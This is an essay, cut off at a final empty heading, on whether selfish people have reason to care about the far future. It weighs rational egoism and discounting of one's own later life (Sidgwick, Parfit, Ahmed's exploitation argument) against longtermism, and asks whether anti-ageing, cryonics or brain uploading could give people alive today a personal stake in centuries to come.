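# Self-interest and the far future: whether selfish people have reason to care about it, and how appeals to self-interest fit with longtermist altruism

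## What do self-interest and longtermism each ask of a person?

Longtermism is the view that the value of what people do today depends mainly on its expected effects in the far future, more than about a hundred years from now. Almost nobody alive today expects to live that long. In *Prudential Longtermism*, a chapter of *Essays on longtermism* (2025), Gustafsson and Kosonen use American mortality data to put a 30-year-old's remaining life expectancy at 50 years. A 30-year-old who hears the case for longtermism may well think that they will be dead in fifty years, so they would do better to live well and leave the year 3000 to the people alive then.

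That thought includes both a report of what she happens to care about and a judgement that it is reasonable to care about nothing else, and only the judgement needs a defence.

### Being selfish and having reason to be

Psychological egoism is the claim that each person has only one ultimate aim, her own welfare. It is an empirical claim about people's motives, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* stresses, and the evidence is against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues, who found that people help more when they feel more empathy. An egoist might explain that people help to end their own discomfort at watching someone suffer, or because they fear blame. So Batson gave high-empathy subjects an easy way to escape the discomfort, and in another test let them believe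 that nobody would learn what they did. Neither change reduced helping. The subjects may have doubted that leaving the room would end their discomfort, but the altruistic explanation did better each time.

A more modest description, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka called "predominant egoism", is still plausible. On this view, people rarely act unselfishly, and they do so mostly when the sacrifice is small and the gain to others large, or when the gain goes to friends, family or a favourite cause. Strangers in the year 3000 are not friends of anyone alive today, but a request to give up a little for a very large gain to them fits the first exception.

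Rational egoism, by contrast, is the view that a person has most reason to do whatever is best for herself over her whole life. The philosopher Derek Parfit called it the Self-interest Theory, and Chappell notes in *Parfit's Ethics* that the wider culture readily equates it with rationality itself. How people behave cannot settle whether it is true. If everyone were selfish, they might all be making a mistake. Nor does a smoker who ruins her health refute rational egoism, since a rational egoist would say that she has acted against reason.

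Under rational egoism, a person should pursue what is best for her over her whole life, which may differ from what she wants. Chappell points out that people may want things other than their own good, and may even fail to want their own good. Because her whole life counts, a rational egoist should not simply aim to live well now. At thirty, she must give her comfort at seventy the same weight as her comfort this year, apart from the risk that she will not reach seventy.

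What self-interest recommends depends on what is good for a person, and philosophers disagree about that. Some say it is pleasure, some say it is the satisfaction of her desires, and others say it is things such as knowledge or virtue that are good for her whether she wants them or not. Kraut (1998), in *Egoism and altruism*, describes an ancient form of egoism on which a person's good lies largely or wholly in acting virtuously. Self-interest would then recommend whatever virtue requires, including care for strangers, and the thirty-year-old's thought would no longer apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a reason to doubt this view. If all of a woman's preferences favour ignoring other people's troubles, and none of them rests on a false belief, it is hard to believe that helping is "really" what makes her better off, though she may still have a duty to help. Below, self-interest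 has its ordinary sense, in which helping others can leave the helper worse off.

A person's motive for an act is what moves her to do it, while the justification is whatever makes the act reasonable or right. The two can differ. MacAskill, one of the philosophers who developed longtermism, writes that the thought of helping unknown future people at first "left me cold". He came to accept the justification before he had much of the motive. A vaccine researcher who works only for her salary has a selfish motive, but an altruist could still justify her work.

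Egoists have used this gap to argue that their view is less harsh than it looks. Everyone needs other people's cooperation, and people cooperate with those who keep promises and show some consideration. An egoist therefore does best to act as if others mattered. She might even do best to become someone who really believes they matter, although the Stanford Encyclopedia entry casts doubt on this, since pretending is usually enough and a real conversion could one day do her serious harm. Even if the argument works among contemporaries, it does not extend to the far future, because it depends on the other party's power to cooperate or retaliate, and people who will live in 2200 can do neither to anyone alive now.

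### What longtermists claim

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) limit their claim to what they regard as the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society or a donor spends money and which career a graduate chooses. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years. This claim is about which options are better, and they argue separately that people *ought* to choose them. Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, uses the word "longtermism" only for the claim about which options are better.

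MacAskill summarizes the case for longtermism in three premises: future people matter, there may be very many of them, and people today can improve future people's lives.

Wilkinson supports the premise that future people count by observing that being born in 2960 instead of 1960 does not change the moral value of someone's well-being. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, offer a choice between sparing one person from torture ten years from now and sparing two people from torture a hundred years from now, with no other consequences, and most readers will choose to spare the two.

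Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would hold 10^17 people, and the expected number of future people is 10^14, or 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as their most cautious figure. Their main estimate is 10^24, because even a tiny chance that people settle other star systems, or that conscious digital minds come to exist, accounts for most of the average.

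The premise that people today can affect the far future is the hardest to establish, since the effects of most acts become impossible to trace within decades. Greaves and MacAskill reply that some conditions, once reached, tend to last. Extinction is the plainest example, and making it slightly less likely changes the expected course of everything afterwards. They guess that $1 billion spent carefully on the safety of artificial intelligence would cut the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something equally bad) by at least 0.001 percentage points. With 10^14 future people at stake, that comes to 100 lives per $100, which they compare with about 0.025 lives per $100 for anti-malarial bed nets.

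The result depends heavily on the inputs. On the same cautious population figure, Greaves and MacAskill's estimates for further asteroid detection (0.00003 lives per $100) and pandemic preparedness (0.02) are lower than the figure for bed nets. They also concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports their AI estimate. Using an older estimate of the asteroid risk, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley put asteroid defence at $400 per life, or 0.25 lives per $100, several thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure. Greaves and MacAskill list the cost-effectiveness numbers among the weakest points of their case.

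Greaves and colleagues defend a limited principle that when one option has much better effects than the others, and the options differ comparatively little in personal sacrifice, people must take it. For example, a person must wade into a pond and ruin her clothes to save a drowning child, but not to fetch a child's football. Greaves and MacAskill think the principle applies most clearly to where a person directs the money she already gives away, or the career she already means to devote to doing good. They are less sure how much she should give. They also leave open whether there is a limit to what morality can require, but say that hardly anyone in a rich country is near such a limit.

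So the thirty-year-old's objection applies to only part of what longtermists ask. If she gives a tenth of her income to charity, moving the gift from bed nets to pandemic preparedness costs her nothing extra, so "I want to live well" is no reason to refuse. Her interests and the longtermist's request conflict over whether she gives and how much.

The argument rests on impartial altruism, concern for everyone's good that gives no extra weight to oneself or the people one is close to. An impartial altruist need not be a longtermist, because she could accept that future people count fully and still think that nobody can predictably help them.

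### Three things people call "selfish"

The word "self-interest" covers concern for oneself, for one's family and friends, and for everyone alive today. Only the first is self-interest in the sense of rational egoism.

A parent who would die for her children but cares little about strangers has what the philosopher C. D. Broad called "self-referential altruism". She cares about others for their own sake, and more the closer they are to her. A rational egoist, by contrast, would die for her family only if her own life would go better for ending that way. Concern for family also extends further into the future than self-interest, though not by much. If a child born in 2026 has a daughter at thirty, the family's stake in the future may last until about 2140. People can also harm the future through what they do for themselves and those close to them. Persson and Savulescu (2024) argue in *On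 the Prospects of Longtermism* that harming is practically easier than benefiting, and that the side effects of such actions therefore tend to be bad.

Concern for everyone alive today often rests on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. As Greaves and colleagues summarize it, making people's lives good has value on such a view, but creating good lives does not. The view does not itself single out people who already exist, but Gustafsson and Kosonen set out an argument that leads from it to them. Almost any act with wide effects changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and therefore who will exist a few generations later. Suppose a government conserves a resource for the sake of the year 2300. The people who then enjoy it would not have existed had the government used the resource up. If existing cannot be better for a person than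 never existing (philosophers dispute this), the policy has made none of them better off. On that assumption, we can make better off only people who already exist, and perhaps those who will exist very soon.

Wilkinson illustrates a drawback of this conclusion by comparing two futures. In the first, present people have great lives and a far larger number of later people have okay lives. In the second, present people have okay lives and a similarly large number of different later people have great ones. Judged person by person, the first future is better for some and worse for no one, even though the second has more total well-being, a higher average and less inequality.

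A view that counts everyone alive is a form of altruism, whether or not it is correct. A woman of eighty who accepts it has reason to pay for the safety of infants on other continents. Economists and forum writers often call this view selfish, and the habit is understandable. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what a country could justify spending without placing any value on the welfare of future generations. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, calls the typical person in his model "selfish" because she cares only about her own consumption. The word fits her, but not a government that spends on behalf of the whole population or a citizen who supports the spending for her neighbours' sake.

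A single donation can illustrate how far self-interest and longtermism differ. Greaves and MacAskill consider a gift of $10,000 that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in ten billion. If the extinction would come soon enough to kill everyone now alive, the gift's value in expected lives saved depends on whom the donor counts.

| Whose lives the donor counts | Number of people | Expected lives saved |
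|---|---|---|
| Her own | 1 | 0.0000000001 |
| Her own and those of four people close to her | 5 | 0.0000000005 |
| Everyone alive today | about 8 billion | 0.8 |
| Future people, on the most cautious estimate | 100 trillion | 10,000 |

On that estimate, extending her concern from her own circle to everyone alive multiplies the value of the gift by more than a billion, and extending it to future people multiplies it by about another 12,500. Calling the person-affecting altruist selfish groups her with the egoist, though she is much further from the egoist than from the longtermist.

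### Discounting

People give two reasons for caring less about a later benefit, and both are called discounting. One is the chance of not being alive to enjoy it. If a woman of thirty has an 80% chance of living to seventy, a pleasure at seventy is worth 0.8 of the same pleasure now, and no rational egoist will object. The other is pure time preference, which is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. At a rate of 2% a year, forty years of it reduce the pleasure to about 0.45 of its value, and both reasons together reduce it to about 0.36. (Economists also discount future money because they expect people to be richer, but that reason applies to money, not well-being.) For the year 3000 the egoist needs only the first reason, because if she has no chance of being alive, the benefit is worth nothing to her whatever her rate of time preference. A longtermist counts other people's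 lives, so she has to allow for the chance that humanity dies out but not for her own death. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, a benefit a thousand years away keeps less than one part in twenty thousand of its value, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest positive rate would defeat their case. They report that almost all moral philosophers reject such a rate, though economists are more divided.

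### What the answer turns on

An earlier draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism* has a footnote on how much attention it would be prudent for self-interested people to give the distant future if they were going to live until the Earth became uninhabitable. The answer is presumably a great deal. A self-interested thirty-year-old may therefore differ from a longtermist less in her attitude to time than in the length of her life and her lack of concern for other people's lives.

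Whether a self-interested person is right to ignore the far future depends partly on whether she may discount her own later years. If she may neglect herself at seventy, she has little reason to think about anything later. It also depends on how long she might live. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of radical life extension could mean that most of the expected well-being of some people alive today lies more than a hundred years away. What she can change matters too, because one ten-billionth of her own life is not worth $10,000 to her. Finally, it depends on whether egoism is defensible. Parfit denied that it is, arguing that anyone who asks why she should make sacrifices for other people can equally ask why she should make them now for herself at seventy.

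## May a self-interested person care less about her own distant future?

A self-interested thirty-year-old can ignore the year 3000 because she will be dead by then. But she needs a theory of discounting to justify neglecting herself at eighty, or to justify enjoying everything now if she thinks she might live for several centuries. On the traditional view, caring less about her later self in these cases would be a mistake.

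### Equal concern for every year

The English philosopher Henry Sidgwick (1907) wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The words "as such" allow a person to prefer a present good because it is more certain. She may also think a week ten years from now more important than this week, if she will have more means of enjoying it by then. Sidgwick ruled out only pure time preference, which is giving a good more or less weight merely because of when it occurs. He thought his principle as self-evident as an axiom of mathematics. He did not tie it to pleasure, and it applies to any account on which the good of a life is a whole made up of the good in its parts.

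Temporal neutrality is the view that a person should give equal weight to her well-being at every time in her life. Moreno, in *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, illustrates it with a visit to the dentist. If you go, your well-being is −5 now and 10 later. If you stay at home, it is 10 now and −50 later. If both periods count equally, going is better, with a total of 5 compared with −40 for staying at home. Staying at home would be better only if the later period counted for less than a quarter as much as the present one.

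Someone who is neutral about timing must still decide how to combine the good of different times. Sidgwick added it up, while other philosophers would maximize the average or make the worst period as good as possible. Moreno points out that adding and averaging rank lives of equal length the same way. They can rank lives of different lengths differently. Someone who averages would turn down three hundred extra good years if they were slightly duller than her life so far, though she is as neutral about timing as Sidgwick was.

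### The bias towards the near

Few people live up to this standard. In *Rationality and Time*, read to the Aristotelian Society in 1983, Parfit called the common attitude "the bias towards the near" and drew on David Hume's description of it. When Hume considered what he would do in a year's time, he always resolved to choose the greater good, but as the time came closer, a new inclination towards the present good made the resolution hard to keep. Parfit imagines deciding that in five minutes he will wrench a plaster off his leg in one go, then easing it off hair by hair when the moment comes. Someone may likewise plan to spend the first half of her career in a tedious job that leads to the top, then change her mind on the day the career begins.

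These reversals happen because people discount the near future more steeply than the further future. A preference for sooner is not enough to produce them. Suppose someone gives a pleasure that is *t* months away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*). She can have 6 units of pleasure on 1 May or 10 units on 1 June. On 1 March, the May pleasure is worth 6/3 = 2 to her and the June pleasure 10/4 = 2.5, so she plans to wait. On 1 May, the smaller pleasure is worth 6 and the larger one 10/2 = 5, so she takes the smaller.

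To test whether the bias is irrational, Parfit imagines a man, Proximus, who knows all the facts, thinks clearly and has no regrets. Proximus regularly puts off pains, knowing this will make them much worse. One objection is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. Parfit considers this by far the best objection to the bias, but he denies that a rational egoist can use it, because a pain is no less painful for being someone else's either.

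The egoist might say instead that the bias makes Proximus's life go worse. Parfit replies that an attitude can be bad for a person without being irrational, as grief often is. He also argues that the bias is bad for Proximus only if every part of his future counts equally, which Proximus disputes.

### What a constant rate does

A person can care less about her distant future without ever reversing her plans, if she discounts it at a constant rate. At 3% a year, a year of life fifty years away counts about 0.23 times as much as a year now (1/1.03^50). At a hundred years the weight is about 0.05, and at a thousand years about one part in seven trillion. A thirty-year-old with this rate would give up four good years around eighty to gain one now.

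Even if she were certain to live forever in good health, all her future years would be worth about 33 undiscounted years to her, and those after the first century would account for less than two of the 33. Unless later life became vastly better than life now, she would have little personal stake in the far future, however long she lived. Her discount rate also affects how long she should be willing to wait for safer superintelligence.

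The discount rate here has to apply to well-being. Ahmed (2018) points out in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that the usual reasons for wanting money sooner do not carry over, because nobody can invest well-being and an extra unit of it is by definition worth as much as the last. He thinks one argument for discounting well-being that is certain to come, Parfit's, "seems to have a chance of working".

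### Discounting for weaker connection

Parfit's argument, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), starts from what connects a person at one time to herself at another. If she sees a red car in the morning and remembers it in the afternoon, that memory is a direct psychological connection. Beliefs and character traits that she keeps are also direct connections, as are intentions that she carries out. Connectedness depends on how many of these connections there are. Parfit suggests calling it strong when there are at least half as many as almost everyone has over an ordinary day.

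A woman of thirty is strongly connected psychologically to herself tomorrow, but probably not to herself at eighty. She is still psychologically continuous with herself at eighty, because each stage of her life in between is strongly connected to the next. Connectedness comes in degrees, unlike continuity, which either holds or doesn't.

Parfit argued that a self-interested person can rationally care less about her further future. In his view, psychological connectedness and psychological continuity both give her reason to be specially concerned about her own future, and it can be rational to care less when one of these grounds is weaker. Connectedness is nearly always weaker over longer periods.

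The discount depends on how weak the connection is, not on how late the future comes. Suppose she fell into a dreamless sleep for two hundred years and woke with her memories and character intact. On Parfit's argument, she would have no reason to discount the day she woke, while a 3% yearly rate would reduce it to about 0.003 of its value. If an illness were going to erase most of her memories next month, she could discount next month heavily on Parfit's argument, but the 3% rate would barely reduce its value. Gustafsson and Kosonen therefore say that this is not the pure time preference that Sidgwick rejected.

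It is hard to say how large the discount should be. On the simplest reading, her concern for a future time is proportional to the share of her present mental states that will still be directly linked to her then. If half of them are after one year and a tenth after five, a pleasure in five years is worth a fifth of the same pleasure in one year. But Parfit said that continuity, an overlapping chain of such links, matters too. If continuity accounts for a fifth of her concern, a year of life a thousand years away still counts at least a fifth as much as a year now, provided the chain is unbroken. Gustafsson and Kosonen let continuity weaken with each link, which removes this minimum and limits how much a very long life as a computer simulation would be worth to the person uploaded.

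### Ahmed's objection

Ahmed argues that a person who discounts her future in Parfit's way will accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off on some days and better off on none. He first defines two properties of discounting patterns.

One property is delay-consistency. At any single moment, a delay-consistent person minds delays of the same length equally, whenever they begin. For example, she minds a week's delay starting next week exactly as much as one starting in three weeks. The other property is stationarity, which compares judgements made at different moments. A stationary person always has the same attitude to well-being at a given distance in time, so her attitude on Monday to Wednesday's well-being is the same as her attitude on Tuesday to Thursday's.

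Ahmed gives the example of Alice, who is stationary but not delay-consistent. When a one-day delay begins two days from now, she counts well-being on the later day at 0.8 of its value on the earlier one, but when the delay begins tomorrow, she counts it at only 0.2. On Monday she can look forward to 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday.

On Monday a trader offers her 30 extra units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. She accepts, because she currently values 30 Thursday units at 24 Wednesday units. On Tuesday he offers her 10 extra units on Wednesday in exchange for 40 on Thursday. Wednesday is now tomorrow, and she values 40 Thursday units at only 8 Wednesday units, so she accepts again.

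| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice starts with | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

She has lost ten units on each day through trades she wanted to make. Ahmed correctly adds that foresight would not prevent this loss. On Monday she would know that she was going to accept Tuesday's offer whether or not she accepted Monday's. She would still accept Monday's offer, because accepting it would leave her with 50 and 50, worth 90 Wednesday units to her on Monday, while refusing it would leave her with 70 and 20, worth 86.

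Someone who discounts at a constant rate would not make both trades. Economists call this kind of discounting exponential, because the weight of a future day is a fixed factor raised to the power of its distance. When such a person compares Wednesday with Thursday, the wait until Wednesday cancels out, so her comparison is the same on Monday and Tuesday. She would make the first trade only if she counted Thursday at more than two-thirds of Wednesday, and the second only if she counted it at less than a quarter. A perfectly neutral person would take the first trade, refuse the second and end with 130 units.

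So, given stationarity, Ahmed's test rules out any pattern of discounting that is not exponential, including the one Hume noticed in himself. Proximus could be biased towards the near and still pass if he discounted at a constant rate, however much he sacrificed his old age.

According to Ahmed, Parfit's argument fails the test because different kinds of connection fade at different rates. In a lump of metal that is half polonium-212 and half uranium-235, the polonium decays very fast and the uranium very slowly, so the lump loses many of its atoms at the start and few once mostly uranium remains. A person's links to her present self follow the same pattern if everyday memories fade quickly and character traits last.

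Ahmed supposes, with deliberately exaggerated figures, that Alice loses half her memory links and a fifth of her character links each day, and that the two kinds matter equally. The share of links that survives is 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.32 after three. A one-day delay that begins tomorrow leaves a pleasure with about 0.68 of its value (0.445/0.65), while one that begins the day after leaves about 0.72. She is therefore delay-inconsistent. The gap is small, but a patient trader could exploit it to take her from 100 units on each day to 99 on Wednesday and 98 on Thursday.

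Giving some weight to continuity does not help Alice, because continuity enters the calculation as a link that never fades. Adding such a link to a mixture of fast and slow decay still gives a curve that is steep at first and flatter later. Ahmed proves that this holds for any mixture in which at least two rates differ. Alice could instead discount by the chance that the chain of continuity will have broken, and that pattern may well be exponential. But then she is discounting for uncertainty, which Sidgwick already allowed.

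### May her patience change?

The trader needs Alice to be stationary, but Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that it is unclear why she should be. Suppose she knows on Monday that she will lose a lot of her memories on Thursday and very few before then. On Monday she will care a good deal about her well-being on Wednesday. On Wednesday she will care less about her well-being on Friday, which is just as far away but comes after the memory loss. If concern should follow connectedness, that is the right attitude.

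The example shows that Parfit's followers should not accept stationarity as a general rule, but Ahmed's argument doesn't require it to hold generally. He says his model describes periods in which a person expects no particular disruption. In an ordinary week, her links to her Monday self fade after Monday in the same way as her links to her Tuesday self fade after Tuesday. If concern follows connectedness, her attitudes will then be stationary too, and the trader only has to wait for such a week.

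To be safe from him in ordinary weeks, Alice would have to grow more patient at exactly the right rate. Ahmed gives a formula for this. Under it, at the start, delaying a pleasure from tomorrow to the day after reduces its value to her by 33%, while delaying it from the eighth day to the ninth reduces it by 10%. A week later, when that eighth day has become tomorrow, delaying the pleasure to the day after still reduces its value by 10%, so she never changes her mind. But nothing about her connections explains why she should have become more patient, since they may fade just as fast as before.

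Growing more patient is reasonable for someone who does not know her own yearly risk of dying. She should discount the near years more steeply than the far ones, because if she reaches the far ones she was probably at low risk all along. Each year she survives is evidence of low risk, so she should become more patient, and Ahmed notes that her preferences need not reverse. Her attitude changes because she has learned something, whereas a person who discounts for weaker connection learns nothing comparable by living through another ordinary week.

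Alice's defender would do better to ask whether being open to exploitation is irrational. Parfit's remark that an attitude can be bad for us without being irrational is not enough here, because Proximus at least gets something he wants sooner, whereas Alice ends up worse off on both days and at every moment would rather have kept what she started with. A stronger defence would compare Alice on Monday and Alice on Tuesday to a couple who take turns managing the household budget and keep undoing each other's decisions. The result is bad for both, though neither need be irrational. Whether that comparison is fair depends on how far Parfit was right that the same person at different ages is like different people. Ahmed claims only that exploitability is a reason to call a form of discounting irrational.

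### Recent arguments about neutrality

Meghan Sullivan defends neutrality in her book *Time Biases* (2018). In a review, Campbell (2019) finds two principles behind most of her arguments. The first is that a rational person wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. Someone who takes a small good now instead of a larger one later violates this principle, because she makes her remaining life go worse. The second is that a rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences, and Sullivan holds that distance from the present is arbitrary.

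Neither principle would trouble Proximus. He would say that his life goes as well as possible when its nearer parts count for more, and that distance is not arbitrary, because it gives him a reason to care less. Dorsey, in *Should We Delay Gratification?*, believes in neutrality but calls it "especially difficult to argue for". Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias*, finds it surprisingly hard to justify the common view that some ways of caring about time are rational and others are not. Sidgwick would have said that neutrality is self-evident and needs no argument. Parfit distrusted such intuitions because they may result from more than two thousand years of teaching the Self-interest Theory.

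Sullivan also rejects Parfit's case for caring less about our future selves when our connections to them are weaker. She describes Jonathan, an extroverted and overworked lawyer who goes on a meditation retreat and becomes quiet and peaceful, attending only to his breath and his movements. She thinks that before the retreat he has as much reason as usual to care how he will fare during it. Campbell replies that the retreat may only bring out a quiet disposition Jonathan had all along, in which case his connectedness has not weakened. If the retreat instead changed his underlying disposition and removed all his present goals, it seems less obvious that he must care just as much about the man he will become.

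Neutrality is hardest to defend when the pain is in the past. Parfit imagines waking in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, in agony, or he will have a one-hour operation later today, also in agony. While the nurse finds out which, he hopes it was the ten-hour one. Most people would hope the same, though it would mean nine more hours of pain in their lives. If that hope is reasonable, then it can matter when a pain happens, and Proximus may ask why it should not also matter how far off a future pain is.

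A prisoner who will certainly be tortured this afternoon can no more change that than he can change last week's torture, yet he regards the two differently. So the fact that we cannot change the past does not explain why we care less about it. Sullivan accepts the consequence and condemns caring less about the past as well as caring less about the distant future. Campbell points out that Sullivan's two principles then conflict in the case of the hospital patient. His life from now on goes better if he has already had the long operation, but his life as a whole contains less pain if he is due to have the short one. Campbell suggests rewriting the first principle to cover the whole life.

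Many philosophers prefer what *The Rationality of Near Bias toward Both Future and Past Events* describes as the traditional hybrid view, on which a person may care less about past pains but not about distant future ones. *Against a normative asymmetry between near- and future-bias* (2023) questions an assumption used to support this view, that the bias against the past and the bias against the distant future have different psychological causes. Sullivan traces both biases to our ancestors, who had little control over the distant future and none over the past, and so benefited from feeling most strongly about what was close at hand.

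The hybrid view is still adequate for someone deciding how to live from now on. She can be glad that an operation is behind her and still count each of her remaining years equally, because none of her choices will move a pain into the past. Parfit granted that such a view might be justified, although anyone who holds it must give up the simple claim that timing never matters.

### Other people's futures

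Suppose Parfit is right that a self-interested person may, at thirty, discount her life at eighty because her psychological connections to it are weaker. That would still give her no reason to discount the lives of people in 2200. She has hardly any such connections to a stranger alive today either, so they cannot explain why that stranger should count for more than a stranger in 2200. Each of those strangers is also as closely connected to their own life as she is to hers.

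An egoist doesn't need the argument to justify disregarding people in 2200. She disregards them because they are not her, and she would do the same if they were alive today.

Pure time preference could apply to everyone. If a pleasure mattered less merely because it came later, that would be as true of a stranger's pleasure as of one's own. This claim about the value of pleasures is much stronger than the claim that a person may favour her own near future. Sidgwick rejected the stronger claim as firmly for other people's happiness as for one's own. He allowed a discount only because later people's existence, and our effects on them, are less certain.

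Discounting one's own old age may strengthen other people's claims. Sung (2023), in *Time Bias and Altruism*, argues that because we care less about our distant future, we morally ought to care more about other people's present well-being than about our own well-being beyond some point in the future. At 3% a year, the thirty-year-old counts a pleasure at eighty as 0.23 of a pleasure now. If she gives a stranger's present pleasure even a third of the weight of her own, it outweighs her pleasure at eighty. The published version, *Time Bias and Altruism* (2025), extends a similar conclusion to people who are biased only about their own future, whether or not the bias is rational, and argues that this bias creates some moral pressure to give long-term savings to charity. The argument favours people who need help now over people in the year 3000, and it will not persuade someone who gives other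 people no weight.

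## Could life extension give people alive today a personal stake in the far future?

Life extension could undermine the thirty-year-old's assumption that she will be dead by the year 3000. Gustafsson and Kosonen base a claim they call prudential longtermism on this possibility. The claim is true of a person if what people do now affects her expected well-being mainly through its effects in the far future, so it can be true of a child but false of her grandfather. It does not depend on anyone caring about other people or on life extension being likely, and Gustafsson and Kosonen concede that the technologies they discuss may be far-fetched.

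### The weak and the strong form

In the weak form, the far future matters more to a person's expected well-being than the next hundred years do. In the strong form, it matters so much more that she can often ignore the next hundred years when working out what is good for her.

Gustafsson and Kosonen test both forms by counting expected years of life. A technology makes the weak form true of someone if it gives her more expected years after the next hundred years than within them. It makes the strong form true if it gives her at least 10,000 times as many after as within, a figure they admit is somewhat arbitrary. Someone certain to live through the next hundred years would need a life expectancy of about a million years to meet the strong standard.

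Counting years is a shortcut that assumes the later years will be roughly as good as the earlier ones and that people can do something now to make them better or worse. The philosopher Larry Temkin worries that a very long life may become boring, as his favourite rock music did after he played it too often. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply that he could try new music. If a person's later centuries were bound to be neutral, though, nothing anyone did now could improve them.

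### Anti-ageing

People who stopped ageing would still die of accidents and infections. Gustafsson and Kosonen assume a constant yearly risk of death of 0.13%, the rate for thirty-year-old Americans in 2019. The chance of surviving a given number of years is then 0.9987 raised to that number, which is 27% for 1,000 years and about two in a million for 10,000. Life expectancy is 1/0.0013, or about 770 years.

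Whether this makes the weak form true of our thirty-year-old depends on the chance that anti-ageing works for her. It has to arrive in time, and she has to be able to use it. Call that chance *q*. If anti-ageing works for her, she can expect about 93.7 years of life within the next hundred years and about 675.5 after them. If it does not, she can expect 50 years, all within the next hundred. The weak form therefore holds when

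675.5*q* > 93.7*q* + 50(1 − *q*)

Collecting the terms gives 631.8*q* > 50, so *q* must be greater than about 8%. At 8%, she can expect about 54 years of life before the hundred-year mark and about 54 after it.

The threshold is lower for older people because they have fewer ordinary years left for the long life to outweigh. It is about 3% for someone with twenty years left, though she is also less likely to be alive when the treatment arrives.

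The threshold depends heavily on the yearly risk of death. Better medicine might halve that risk, which would lower the thirty-year-old's threshold to under 4%. But the 0.13% figure leaves out rare disasters such as large wars and human extinction. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six existential risk over the next hundred years. If all of that were extinction risk, and it recurred every century, her life expectancy with anti-ageing would fall to about 320 years and her threshold would rise to about a quarter.

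The calculation also gives every year equal weight. Suppose she values each year 1% less than the one before, whether from pure time preference or because she is less psychologically connected to later years. Then even if anti-ageing were certain to work, the next hundred years would be worth more to her than all the years after them. The two periods would be worth the same at a discount rate of about 0.6% a year.

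Anti-ageing treatment cannot make the strong form true if her yearly risk of dying from other causes stays close to today's level. Even if the treatment were certain to work, she could expect to live only about seven times as many years after the next century as during it. For that ratio to reach 10,000, her yearly risk of dying would have to fall to one in a million, about 1,300 times lower than it is now. If the treatment had only a 10% chance of working for her, the risk would have to fall to about one in 5.5 million.

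Gustafsson and Kosonen do not estimate *q*. They say that anti-ageing research has made some significant progress and may soon move from animals to human trials, and they cite a 2020 review by Partridge and colleagues as an optimistic overview. They also cite a less hopeful 2015 assessment by Eileen Crimmins, who warned that treatment may have to begin at a very young age. If she is right, a newborn could have a much better chance than a thirty-year-old, and successful research could come too late for all of today's adults. Neither progress in animals nor the start of human trials would show that a particular adult's chance is above 8%.

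### Cryonics

Someone who dies before anti-ageing treatments arrive could try to wait for them through cryonics, which keeps a brain or whole body at a very low temperature after legal death in the hope that future medicine can repair and revive it. One current method, vitrification, hardens the brain like glass so that no ice crystals form and damage the cells. Liquid nitrogen then keeps it cold. Nobody knows how to revive a brain stored this way, and scientists disagree about whether it will ever be possible.

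A revived brain might also have lost its memories, although one team claims progress in preserving long-term memory in worms. How bad that loss would be depends on what it takes for a person to survive. If psychological continuity is what matters, waking without any memories or other links to her earlier life would be as bad for her as death, but if having the same brain is enough, she could survive the loss.

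Even after a perfect revival, she could still die in an accident. To reach the strong form, the yearly risk of her brain being destroyed beyond repair would again have to be at most one in a million. Cryonics therefore supports the weak form at best, though it could preserve her until there are better ways of extending life. She might also wake to a life that is worse than none, a risk left out of the usual sales argument that a dead customer has nothing to lose.

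### One long simulation

Uploading would mean scanning a person's brain and running a simulation of it on a computer. Because a simulation can have backups and needs no body, it might run for as long as civilization lasts and somebody wants to keep it running. Uploading therefore looks like a way for a person to live a million years.

But a simulation that lasts so long will change, and its later centuries are worth something to the original woman only if continuity matters as well as direct connections. To work out how much, Gustafsson and Kosonen multiply the strengths of the connections between successive years. Suppose the simulation keeps a share *w* of its psychology from each year to the next and has no direct memory of anything earlier. Its first year then counts for *w* of an ordinary year, its second for *w*², and so on. If every year is equally pleasant, a simulation that never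 ends is worth *w*/(1 − *w*) ordinary years.

| Share of its psychology the simulation keeps each year | Worth of an endless simulation, in ordinary years | Portion that comes after the first century |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 0.0002 |
| 99% | 99 | 36 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 904 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 999,900 |

Only the last row reaches the strong form. Gustafsson and Kosonen doubt that a simulation would keep so much. Each year's self would want the next year's self to remember it, since that makes the future matter more to it, but it has no similar reason to want the next self to keep remembering earlier ones. Keeping everything would also take more and more computer memory, which would be more useful for other things.

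The total could still grow without limit if life kept improving fast enough to make up for the forgetting. At 90% retention, well-being would have to rise by more than 11% every year, indefinitely. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a post on Carl Shulman's blog, notes that the long-term stakes would be larger on person-affecting views if faster thought let people live more subjective years per calendar year. However, a simulation that forgets a tenth of its psychology each subjective year would still be worth only nine ordinary years if it ran faster, though it would reach that total sooner.

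### Many copies

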